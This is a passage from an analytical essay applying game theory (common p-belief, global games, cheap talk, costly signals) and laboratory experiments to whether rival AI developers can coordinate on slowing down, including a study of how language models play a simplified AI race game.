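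Common p-belief can be tested without checking infinitely many levels of belief. A fact is common p-belief if an event with two properties has happened: whenever the event happens, everyone assigns probability at least p to its having happened, and everyone assigns probability at least p to the fact. At s = 0.9, the event that both developers have found evidence passes this test for p = 0.9, because each is then certain that danger is high and 90 percent sure that the other has the evidence too. At s = 0.6, no event passes for p = 2/3.

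In the two-developer example, suppose that each developer correctly understands how the other decides. A developer paces only if it believes there is at least a two-thirds probability that danger is high and its rival paces. The event that both developers pace therefore passes the same test for p = 2/3, so both can pace only when high danger is common 2/3-belief.

If the evidence is conclusive, common 2/3-belief is also enough to make pacing an equilibrium, because the only remaining doubt is about the rival. If the evidence is inconclusive, stronger common belief is needed, because a developer that thinks high danger and its rival's pacing are each two-thirds likely may put the chance of both as low as one third. Common 5/6-belief is always enough, because two doubts of at most one sixth each cannot add up to more than one third.

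The mail game never supplies common 2/3-belief, however many messages arrive. Any event that might pass the test has an earliest point in the exchange at which it can occur. A developer at that point thinks its last message probably got lost, in which case its rival is at an earlier point, outside the event. The event therefore fails for any p of one half or more. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, uses an example with the same structure to show that receiving information can destroy common p-belief. With the developers' numbers, the effect is large. If neither had learned anything, high danger would have been common 0.8-belief, and both could have paced for 4 each. In the mail game they always race, and get an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. (Public signals can also lower welfare, for different reasons.)

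Morris also warns against mistaking a weaker chain of beliefs for common p-belief. Suppose the first developer is 99 percent sure that danger is high, 99 percent sure that the second is 99 percent sure of it, 99 percent sure that the second is 99 percent sure that the first is, and so on forever. Suppose the same is true of the second developer. This chain alternates between the developers, whereas each level of common p-belief concerns what *both* believe. When p is below 1, a developer may be confident of each of several things but much less confident that all of them are true. Morris constructs cases in which the alternating chain about a fact holds almost all the time, yet the fact is never even common 0.51-belief.

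### When the evidence is a matter of degree

So far, the developers have either found conclusive evidence or found none. Suppose instead that danger varies in degree, measured by a number t. A developer that paces rather than races gains t if its rival paces and t − 3 if its rival races. The high-danger table is the case t = 1, where these gains are +1 and −2. A developer should pace if it believes its rival will pace with probability at least 1 − t/3, so the greater the danger, the less confident it needs to be that its rival will pace.

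If t is common knowledge, racing is better when t is below 0 and pacing is better when t is above 3, whatever the rival does. Between 0 and 3, the game is a stag hunt, in which joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria. With common knowledge, pacing is therefore possible at every t above 0 but guaranteed only above 3.

If each developer instead sees t with a small private error, the game becomes a global game, a type of model that van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through an example in which two players decide whether to invest. Multiplying its payoffs by three gives the game above, with pacing in place of investing. The errors are normally distributed, and all values of t are equally likely in advance.

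A developer whose reading is x thinks its rival's reading is equally likely to be above or below x. Suppose both developers use the same cutoff, and each paces only if its own reading is above it. A developer whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival has a one-half chance of pacing, so its expected gain from pacing is ½t + ½(t − 3) = t − 1.5. It must be indifferent at the cutoff, so the cutoff is 1.5.

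Repeated reasoning rules out any other behaviour. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A developer with a reading below 0 races. One with a reading slightly above 0 sees nearly an even chance that its rival's reading is below 0, so it races too. The first round of this reasoning rules out pacing at any reading below about 0.21. Once both developers know that, the second round rules it out below 0.37, the third below 0.51, and further rounds raise the limit to 1.5. The same argument works downward from 3, where pacing is best whatever the rival does. It rules out racing above 2.79, then 2.63, then 2.49, and eventually above 1.5. With smaller errors, the steps are shorter but still end at 1.5.

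| Danger, t | Confidence needed in the rival | If t is common knowledge | With slightly noisy private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | either outcome possible | both race |
| 1 (high-danger table) | 67% | either outcome possible | both race |
| 2 | 33% | either outcome possible | both pace |
| 2.7 | 10% | either outcome possible | both pace |
| 3.5 | none | both pace | both pace |

A value of 1.5 is also where pacing becomes risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or not. Van Damme and Carlsson prove that this holds generally for games with two players and two actions. As the errors shrink towards zero, rational players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. Morris and Shin add that developers can reach the same choice without the long chain of reasoning, by assuming even odds about their rival.

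Private evidence therefore hinders restraint in one range of t and helps it in another. When t is 1, both developers race even if their measurements are almost perfect and each is sure that joint pacing would be best. If t were common knowledge, they could pace. When t is 2, private evidence ensures that they pace, but with common knowledge each might race because it expects the other to. A precise enough public estimate of t has the same effect as common knowledge here, because it brings back the second equilibrium.

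The guarantee of pacing depends on an assumption that may not hold for AI. The argument from above can start only if each developer thinks danger might be so great that it would pace even against a racing rival. RAND's model has no such level of danger, because a single racer imposes the full harm c on both sides. With the earlier payoffs for that model, pacing gains c − 2 if the rival paces and loses 2 if the rival races, however large c is. If the rival is equally likely to pace or race, the expected gain from pacing is c/2 − 2, so private evidence rules out pacing when c is below 4. When c is above 4, joint racing remains possible alongside pacing, so private evidence no longer guarantees restraint.

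Developers with private evidence always race at t = 1, while the informed developers at s = 0.9 could pace with the same payoffs, because the two groups have different forms of evidence. A developer either makes a discovery or doesn't, with no borderline cases, and everyone who makes it can be 90 percent sure that the rival has too. When the evidence is a measurement on a sliding scale, a developer whose reading lands on the cutoff will see only an even chance that its rival's reading is higher, wherever the cutoff is set. Two developers could therefore find it easier to coordinate on a dramatic test result than on a very accurate estimate of risk.

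With more developers, the danger may have to be even greater before anyone paces on private evidence. Suppose again that there are five developers and that pacing is worthwhile only if all of them do it. A developer whose reading is at the cutoff then has a one-in-five chance that the other four all have higher readings, which raises the cutoff from 1.5 to 2.4. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the basic result to any number of players and actions, provided that each player has more reason to choose a higher action when the others do. It finds that small errors still leave only one outcome, but the exact form of the errors may determine which one. The figure of 1.5 is therefore more reliable for two developers with two choices than for a whole industry.

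### What "requires common knowledge" can mean

Nearly all coordination would be impossible if it literally required common knowledge, as people often say it does. Halpern and Moses describe a message that is guaranteed to arrive, either at once or after a short delay ε, but doesn't record when it was sent. The sender must wait ε before she knows that the receiver has it. The receiver can't tell whether the message was delayed, so he must wait a further ε before he knows that she knows, and each additional round of "she knows that he knows" takes another ε. Common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so they never reach it, even if ε is a billionth of a second.

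Common knowledge has to arise for everyone at the same instant, and no practical system can guarantee that. Halpern and Moses accept that, strictly speaking, even the father in the muddy children puzzle cannot create it, because the children may take in his words at slightly different moments. The need for simultaneity, not the infinite number of levels, makes common knowledge unattainable. Fagin and colleagues point out that it is still out of reach in a system with finitely many possible states, where it amounts to some finite number of levels. They suggest either describing time more coarsely, so that events a moment apart count as simultaneous, or settling for less exact coordination.

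*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes changing the definition of common knowledge. The new definition is based on what each person knows at the time of an event in their own life, such as sending or receiving a letter. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to reach another city but always arrives. When the sender releases it, she knows that the receiver will know the letter's contents when it arrives. He will know then that she knew this when she released it, and so on through every level. Under the new definition, the contents are common knowledge even though the two events happen hours apart, because neither ever happens without the other.

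The mail game remains a problem under this definition because its messages may never arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses say that common knowledge fails there in substance as well as in form. They also say that when a failure to coordinate causes only a finite loss, common p-belief, with the same relaxed timing, replaces common knowledge. So it does little harm if one AI developer reads a safety report on Monday and another reads it on Thursday, provided both still have time to act, but it does matter if one has to wonder whether the other will ever read it.

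The claim that restraint requires common knowledge is therefore best understood as a claim about common p-belief, where p depends on the payoffs. In the high-danger table, p is two thirds. Both developers can be privately certain of the danger without having common p-belief at that level. A public announcement could create it, and so could tests reliable enough for each developer to assume that its rival's test also succeeded.

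If the required p is below one half, widespread private knowledge is usually enough. Morris cites a bound that he and Atsushi Kajii proved for this case. Suppose t is 2, so a developer needs only one-third confidence in its rival, and there was a 95 percent chance in advance that both would find conclusive evidence. Then high danger is common 1/3-belief at least 90 percent of the time, however the developers' findings are related. An announcement is thus most useful when the danger is great enough that joint pacing is best, but too small for pacing to be the better choice against a rival equally likely to pace or race. The high-danger table falls in that range.

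## Do people act differently when a fact is common knowledge?

In the models, an announcement can turn joint racing into joint pacing even when it gives no one new information about the danger. Experimenters have looked for the same effect in people. They offer strangers a chance to gain by acting together and vary how they learn about that chance.

Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested this with a stag hunt. People chose between working alone for a certain profit and working with a partner for a larger one, which they would get only if the partner chose the same. In the cover story, described in Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), the partners are a butcher and a baker. Sometimes each partner heard privately what they could earn together. Sometimes a messenger also told them something about what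 the other knew, which gave them only two or three levels of knowledge. Sometimes a loudspeaker announced the news to both. More people tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in the other two cases. The four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

Participants in the butcher-and-baker study seem to have treated the loudspeaker more as a cue that it was safe to go ahead than as information to reason from. A player who reasons like the two developers would need more confidence in the partner when the loss from failure is larger, but Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, note that participants' attempts to coordinate did not follow the payoffs. They also note that people in such experiments have trouble telling one level of shared knowledge from the next.

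Common knowledge can make people less willing to act. Behavioral Scientist gives the example of an apartment building where one tenant has to change the furnace filter or everyone loses heat. A tenant who thinks she alone knows about the chore will do it, but if she knows the others know, she may wait for one of them. Thomas, De Freitas, DeScioli and Pinker tested this in 2016 with groups of two and five, in which one volunteer was enough to help a person in need. When the need was common knowledge, they found the bystander effect, in which each person helps less when more people could help. Announcing a safety problem that any one developer could solve for all of them might likewise make each less inclined to pay for the work.

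### Mistaking a little shared knowledge for common knowledge

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people infer common knowledge from a single public event, as Lewis argued they could. In the first of two studies, 60 participants read stories, including one about two neighbours and a car crash, and rated how certain they were of what one neighbour believed about the other. When the neighbours had watched the crash together, average certainty was 88 out of 100 that he knew of the crash, and 73 for a belief with six nested levels. The researchers also asked whether a belief with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, was justified. In the second study, which used cartoons and 57 participants, 90 percent said yes if the characters had seen the event openly together, compared with 18 percent if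 each had seen it from hiding.

That 18 percent should have been zero. Bolander and colleagues tested how expensive this kind of error can be with a game in which two coworkers arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only her own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, their best choice is to meet in the canteen. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Online players started with $10. Players who stated the highest level of confidence lost 1 cent a round if they met in the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they went to different places.

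A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, who has to go to the office, so the canteen is risky. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague who arrives at 8:50 and has reasoned this way. The same reasoning applies to every earlier time, much as it applies to every message in the electronic mail game, so the only plan that never fails is for both players always to go to the office. That plan would have left each player with $9.80 after ten rounds, but the 680 online players kept $2.36 on average. They went to the canteen with great confidence when they arrived at 8:30 or earlier, and split about evenly between the canteen and the office at 8:50. The 122 students on two artificial intelligence courses in Denmark, who played for no money, also split near 8:50.

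Bolander and colleagues conclude that people treat even shallow shared knowledge as common knowledge, or assume that their partner will. But going to the canteen at 8:30 was a reasonable choice, because most colleagues who arrived at 8:20 or 8:40 went there too. The losses came near the boundary and were ruinous because a failure cost hundreds of times more than a success.

The two developers' payoffs penalize mistakes much less than the canteen players' do. In the mail game, perfect reasoners always race and average 1.2. If each developer instead paces once it has received any message from the other, the first averages 3.3 and the second 3.0, using the same numbers. The second sometimes paces alone because its confirmation gets lost, but that happens only 9 percent of the time when danger is high. So the habit that ruined the canteen players would serve these developers well, and Lederman's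 doubts about the mail game as a description of people look justified.

### When everyone sees slightly different evidence

The loudspeaker removed any doubt about whether the partner had heard the news. Publicity may matter less when everyone knows that everyone has evidence, and the only doubt is whether their readings agree. Global games theory predicts that two outcomes are possible under common knowledge, but that even this small doubt leaves only one.

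Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). The details below come from an earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001). In Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of 15. Each chose between option A, which paid a fixed sum, and option B, which paid an amount Y between 10 and 90 if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The higher Y was, the fewer people had to choose B for it to pay. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 of Y. B corresponds to pacing, since it pays only if enough others choose it too.

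Nearly all the students came to use a cutoff, choosing B when the number was high enough. The table shows the average value of Y above which B succeeded in groups new to the game, alongside the cutoffs that theory allows.

| Sure payoff from A, and support B needs | Public: theory | Public: observed | Private: theory | Private: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, less support | 20 to 73 | 26.6 | 32.4 | 29.4 |
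| 20, more support | 20 to 76 | 40.5 | 41.8 | 44.2 |
| 50, less support | 50 to 73 | 51.6 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| 50, more support | 50 to 76 | 52.8 | 66.0 | 54.7 |

Public information lowered the cutoff in every row, so groups coordinated on B more often, but the average difference was only 2.45 points on an 80-point scale. Groups with public information were no harder to predict, even though in theory public information allows many equilibria and private information allows only one. With private information, the predicted cutoff was fairly accurate when the sure payoff was 20, but students chose B well below it when the sure payoff was 50.

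Heinemann and colleagues found after the fact that choices in the public sessions fitted a simple rule, that each student assumes every other student will choose B with a probability of about two thirds. Two developers who each gave the other a two-thirds chance of pacing would be exactly on the border between racing and pacing under high danger.

This small effect is compatible with the loudspeaker's larger one. A student with a private number knew that 14 others had numbers close to hers, while a butcher with private news did not know whether the baker had heard anything. Announcing the danger should therefore help rival developers most if each doubts that the other has looked for it or found it, and less if each already knows that the other has run similar tests.

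People also use public evidence differently than theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann gave pairs of players both a public and a private signal about an unknown number and rewarded them for choosing close to that number and close to each other. Because a public signal also helps predict what the partner will do, it should carry more weight than an equally precise private one. Players did give it more weight, but less than they would in equilibrium. They kept using the private signal even when only matching the partner counted and the signal was useless, so they failed to coordinate fully. Likewise, a developer may keep relying on its own alarming or reassuring results after a public report, even when following the report would align it with its rivals.

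A public signal can guide behaviour even if it contains no information. In *The Power of Sunspots*, Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) showed players random signals unrelated to their payoffs. Players came to coordinate on a signal when it was public and salient, but did so less when private signals were added. This supports Lewis's point that what people coordinate on need not be true.

All of this evidence concerns players with equal positions. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, found that the global-games prediction works well when players have equal payoffs. When payoffs are unequal, a simpler rule predicts choices better, in which each player treats every possible share of the others choosing each action as equally likely and picks the best response. The calculated cutoffs are therefore less reliable for a leader and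 a laggard than for two evenly matched developers.

### Known and unknown thresholds

A group may agree that disaster is possible and still disagree about how close it is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would cause every member a large loss. When members knew how much the group had to contribute, they nearly always raised enough. They still did so when the size of the loss was uncertain, but cooperation collapsed when the required amount was uncertain.

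Doubt about the size of a loss affects cooperation differently from doubt about how much is needed to prevent it. Suppose ten people will each lose €15 unless the group gives 150 tokens, which cost 50 cents each. If each has promised 15 tokens, anyone who holds one back saves 50 cents but causes everyone to lose €15. This is a stag hunt, and it remains one if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, because the average is still €15. Now suppose the loss is known, but the required number of tokens could be anything from 100 to 200. Each extra token lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the whole group but only 15 cents to the giver. Since a token costs 50 cents, nobody wants to give one. The group is now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though everyone knows about the danger and knows that the others know.

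In a later experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the threshold was and found that groups could still cooperate if the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough.

AI developers disagree about how bad a loss of control would be, and none knows how far capabilities can run ahead of safety work before it happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms move along a safety threshold that both can see. Real firms cannot see the threshold, so each can tell itself that its next step adds only a little risk. On this evidence, common knowledge of roughly where a catastrophe begins encourages restraint more than common knowledge that it would be terrible.

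### AI races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, a company moved one step by developing safely or one and a half steps by developing unsafely, which also paid more immediately. The race ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the company in front won a prize worth £2. If it had developed unsafely, it might then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of its rounds that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Both players knew all of these rules.

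Raising the cap had little effect. Participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time with a cap of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time with a cap of either 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent caps, and found no difference between them. They added the 10 percent treatment later.

The rules help explain this. In a nine-round race at the highest cap, where the prize is 100 points, two companies that always develop safely earn 59 each, and two that always develop unsafely can expect about 7. But a company that makes a single unsafe move against a safe rival wins outright with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect 99. So each player had a strong reason to edge ahead even when the risk was severe and publicly known. The setback also hurts only the company that took the risk, whereas in the high-danger table an accident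 hurts both.

Participants seem to have responded more to each other than to the cap. In the main analysis, a rival's unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that a player would develop unsafely in the next round, and players who were behind took more risks. Neither result was part of the original plan, and both are less firm than the paper's title suggests. Both effects narrowly miss statistical significance in the form of analysis that the researchers preregistered.

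Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player race to seven language models, most of them small, inexpensive versions. Over the first five rounds people developed unsafely 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 and Claude Opus 5 at 33. The models also responded to the risk cap in different ways, as these percentages of unsafe choices show:

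| Player | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Claude Opus 5, which the table omits, developed unsafely almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. These rates rest on small samples, with only ten races behind each model's entry in the table. They also depend heavily on wording. Describing a company's executive as more or less fond of risk changed how often a model chose unsafe development by 50 to 98 percentage points, while people's own appetite for risk, measured beforehand, predicted almost nothing about their choices. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model from another family, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules 97 percent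 of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Simulated races between language models are therefore weak evidence about what people would do, let alone companies.

### From students to firms and states

Results that follow from incentives should transfer best. A token that costs its giver 50 cents and returns 15 is a bad purchase for a student or a government, so the finding that doubt about the threshold undermines cooperation does not depend much on who is playing. The canteen players' overconfidence should transfer less well, because it depends on how individuals reason in a minute or two. A company with analysts and weeks to decide might reason further back, and might then cooperate less.

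Laboratory players also start with a good deal of common knowledge, because the experimenter tells them the payoffs and they know that their partners have the same instructions. Rival developers disagree about the payoffs, and a developer that hears an announcement that danger is high does not learn how much its rival cares. The experiments may therefore exaggerate what one announcement can do. They may also understate what the parties could achieve over several months, since most experiments forbid the players to talk, while executives and diplomats can meet, explain themselves and ask for proof.

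The number of players matters too. Heinemann and colleagues recount stag-hunt experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which pairs learned to choose the best outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 never did when it required everyone to take part. This is more encouraging for two superpowers than for an industry in which any one of many developers can undermine the others' restraint.

None of these experiments compares public with private warnings in a race where a catastrophe would hurt every player. Thomas and colleagues varied how people heard the news, but not in a contest against a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han did include a rival, but they told everyone the same thing.

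## When does a public announcement create common knowledge, and when is it only talk?

An announcement can give rival developers the shared confidence that private tests cannot, but only if every developer receives it and sees that the others have received it too. They must also all understand it the same way and believe its source. Belief is the hardest condition to meet among rivals, because each gains if the others hold back.

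### Seeing that others have heard

Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, explains public ceremonies, rallies and televised events as ways to produce common knowledge. Someone watching a royal procession sees both the monarch and that everyone else is watching. In Chwe's simplest example, two co-workers get separated on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to a drink, and each wants to go only if the other does. Both may hear the shout and still stay on the bus, because neither knows whether the other heard. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, they can both get off.

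The same message has a different effect when people receive it privately. During the 1996 Republican primaries, Bob Dole's campaign paid for more than 10,000 phone calls to Iowa voters attacking a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they matched the campaign's television advertisements. Chwe points out that a television viewer knows other people are watching, while someone who answers the phone has little idea whether anyone else got the call. Similarly, if an official briefed each AI developer separately about a danger, each would have little idea whether the others had been briefed.

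Bad news that arrives gradually may never become common knowledge. When President Sadat tried to raise the price of bread in Egypt in 1977, people rioted. Later governments made the loaves smaller little by little and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with corn flour. Each customer could notice the change without knowing how many others had noticed.

Advertisers pay for publicity of this kind. Apple introduced the Macintosh in an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl. The computer was worth buying only if many other people bought one, and each viewer could tell that millions of others had seen the advertisement. Chwe also finds that advertising on popular television programmes costs more per viewer, and that companies tend to pay this premium when they sell goods that people want only if others buy them too.

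People can hear a message together and still not know how the others understood it. Chwe notes that common knowledge also depends on shared symbols, which let each listener work out what the message means to the rest. Pinker, in *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, argues that blunt statements create common knowledge and polite euphemisms do not. If a developer announces that it "will take appropriate steps", each rival can interpret that differently. Rivals would be less likely to disagree about the meaning of a promise not to start a larger training run before July.

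### Evidence, belief and intention

A developer can announce evidence of danger, its belief that danger is high, or its intention to pace. A rival should pace only if it is confident enough both that danger is high and that the developer will pace. Evidence can settle whether danger is high. A statement of belief also shows that the developer is not one that would race because it sees little danger. A statement of intention directly addresses whether the developer will pace.

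Evidence is the easiest of the three to believe, provided others can check it. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, distinguish "hard" information, which nobody can fake, from "soft" information about a player's preferences, which the player can lie about. A test that rivals can rerun is fairly hard information. A developer's statement that it is worried is soft, and the developer may have a motive to lie. If it privately thinks danger is low, it plans to race, and it gets 6 if its rival paces but only 2 if its rival races, so it would gain 4 by frightening the rival into pacing.

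Evidence of danger also affects whether a promise to pace is credible, because a developer gains by keeping it only when danger is high and it expects its rival to pace too. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call a promise like this self-committing, because a speaker who expects to be believed has reason to keep it. Developers therefore have more reason to believe each other's promises once they share good evidence that danger is high.

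### Aumann's objection

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that even then a promise to pace is no evidence that a developer will pace. Under high danger, a developer that means to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races. A developer that means to pace gets 4 if its rival paces and −1 if its rival races. Either kind of developer does better when its rival paces, so either will promise to pace if promising helps. The rival knows this and learns nothing from the promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is not self-signaling, because the speaker would want the rival to believe it even if it were false.

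Harsanyi and Selten, the two economists who proposed risk dominance, originally gave priority to the equilibrium that is best for everyone. In 1995 Harsanyi wrote that Aumann's argument had helped convince him to use risk dominance alone, which selects joint racing in the high-danger table.

Joseph Farrell replied in 1988, when Aumann's argument was already circulating, that it matters whether a developer speaks before or after it decides what to do. If it has already decided to race, Aumann is right. But if it has not yet decided, it may expect its rival to believe its promise, and then its best choice is to keep that promise. Farrell and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to get both players to hunt stag.

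The objection also assumes that every developer planning to race is willing to lie. Suppose a developer at first thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or race, and every rival that plans to pace promises to do so. If every rival that plans to race makes the same promise, the chance of pacing stays at one half. If half of them refuse to lie, a promise raises that chance to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, which is just enough to make pacing worthwhile.

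### Promises in laboratory stag hunts

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's claim on students in Barcelona. In one of his stag hunts, a player needed to be two-thirds sure that the partner would cooperate before doing the same, as in the high-danger table. Without messages, both players cooperated in 21 percent of pairings. When one player first sent a note stating their intended action, both cooperated in 84 percent. Across three versions of the game, senders who promised to cooperate did so 94 percent of the time.

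When the students played a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of note, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept the promise. Receivers mostly ignored the promises.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. In a second stag hunt, both players cooperated in 13 percent of pairings without notes and 88 percent when the sender wrote the note before choosing. When the sender had to choose before writing the note, and both players knew this, the figure was 38 percent. That average covers six groups that differed widely, since two cooperated nearly all the time and two soon almost stopped. A developer that has already bought the chips and scheduled the training run is in a similar position to the senders who chose first, so rivals have more reason to doubt its promise.

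In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) got a much less encouraging result. They had 160 students in Manchester play one of two stag hunts, with or without first announcing their intentions to each other. In the first game, the safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to play safe gained nothing by misleading the partner. In the second, it paid 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner cooperated, which gave players the motive to deceive that Aumann described.

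| | No motive to deceive | Motive to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated, without talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Kept their word after both had promised | over 96% | under 50% |

In the second game, talk also raised the share of pairings in which one player cooperated while the other played safe, from 27 percent to 47 percent. For developers, that would mean more cases in which one paces alone and gets −1.

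Charness then ran the second Manchester game in Barcelona with notes from only one player, and both players cooperated 84 percent of the time. To explain the gap, he suggests that two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, that handwritten notes may be more convincing than messages on a screen, and that the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. Nobody has established which of these matters, so the size of Aumann's effect remains uncertain. That size could decide the outcome for two developers, because a developer that hears such a promise should pace if rivals keep their promises 94 percent of the time, but race if they keep them less than half the time.

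### When talk can calm an arms race

Players in these experiments know each other's payoffs, but governments and companies often do not. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments, each with a private cost of arming. Their 2011 article uses a simpler version. Suppose each government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, arming alone brings a gain of 0.0016, and staying unarmed while the other arms brings a loss of 1.5. A government whose cost is below 0.0016 will arm whatever the other does, but only about one in 600 has a cost that low. The rest would stay unarmed if they were sure the other would too.

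But they cannot be sure, and that is enough to cause an arms race. The slight risk of meeting a committed hawk leads governments with costs up to 0.004 to arm. The risk of meeting one of these governments then leads those with costs up to about 0.008 to arm, and so on. After 15 rounds, every government arms.

Now let each government first call itself a hawk or a dove, at no cost. Baliga and Sjöström show that there is an equilibrium in which this nearly stops the race if committed hawks are rare enough. With the numbers above, it works like this:

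- The 92 percent of governments with the highest costs say "dove", and stay unarmed if the other also says "dove".
- The 5 percent with the lowest costs also say "dove", but then arm anyway.
- The 3 percent in between say "hawk". Two self-declared hawks both stay unarmed, but a hawk and a dove both arm.

Both governments then stay unarmed about 85 percent of the time. Governments in the middle admit to being hawks because they care most about matching what the other does, and by saying "hawk" they learn exactly what to expect. Their admission stops fear from spreading, because a peaceable government that hears "dove" now faces only about a 5 percent chance that the other is lying, a risk it can accept.

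Few real governments would behave this way, and there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore whatever is said. The model is more useful as a counterexample to Aumann than as a forecast, because it proves that talk alone can carry information even when every speaker wants the other side to disarm.

Talk also has limits. If committed hawks are common, no message can persuade a peaceful government to trust the other, and in a prisoner's dilemma everyone is a committed hawk. In the two-developer example, the committed hawk is a developer that privately thinks danger is low. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk by a third party can make matters worse. Even an extremist known to want conflict can provoke it, because each leader expects the other to react.

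Talks between governments have a mixed record. Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish line and the arms race continued. In 1935, Britain and Germany agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, but Hitler did not intend to respect the treaty when he signed it. Baliga and Sjöström think the 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been sincere on both sides.

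### What makes a statement costly enough to inform

A developer can try to prove its sincerity by giving something up. Suppose that high danger is common knowledge and that, without a signal, both developers would race and get a payoff of 1. One of them publicly gives up 2.5. If it then raced, it would get at most 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 it would have got by staying silent. If both paced, it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Its rival can infer that it means to pace, because only then could it gain from the sacrifice. The same reasoning holds for any sacrifice between 2 and 3.

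The signal fails if the rival suspects that the speaker privately thinks danger is low. A developer that thinks this gains 4 by getting its rival to pace while it races, so it would give up 2.5 as readily as a sincere developer would.

A penalty that falls only on a developer that races works better. Racing beats pacing by at most 2 in either table, so a penalty of more than 2 would make a developer pace whatever it believed about the danger or its rival. The developer could commit to such a penalty by posting a bond or signing a contract, provided someone could detect a breach.

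Developers have made statements of both kinds. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Delay may be expensive, but a company that meant to race could bear the expense too. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This commitment is more informative than the delay if the evaluators can see enough and report what they see, because a company with a secret project would have more to fear from letting them in.

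### When developers disagree in public

When developers announce how likely they think disaster is, they reveal something about their private evidence. In the earlier case, each developer has a 60 percent chance of finding conclusive evidence if danger is high, and one that finds nothing has an estimate of 62 percent. If one developer announces 100 percent and the other 62, the second can infer that the first has found the evidence, and it raises its own estimate to 100. If both announce 62, each learns that the other also found nothing, and both lower their estimates to 39 percent. In either case, the developers learn as much from the announced estimates as they would from sharing their test results.

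The economists John Geanakoplos and Heracles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that two people who keep announcing their estimates and updating on each other's will eventually agree, if they start from the same priors and there are finitely many possibilities. By then their estimates are common knowledge, so by Aumann's agreement theorem they must be equal.

Suppose instead that one developer says 90 percent and the other 10, each hears the other out, and neither moves. Different private evidence cannot explain this, so some other assumption of the theorem must have failed:

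- They may have started from different priors, for example about how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers.
- They may not trust each other's statements. The theorem takes honesty for granted, but a developer that means to race gains from its rival's alarm.
- They may mean different things by "disaster". One may have human extinction in mind and the other a large cyberattack.

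Agreed definitions would resolve the last of these, and checkable evidence would reduce the need for trust. Different priors are harder to overcome, though enough shared evidence usually narrows the disagreement.

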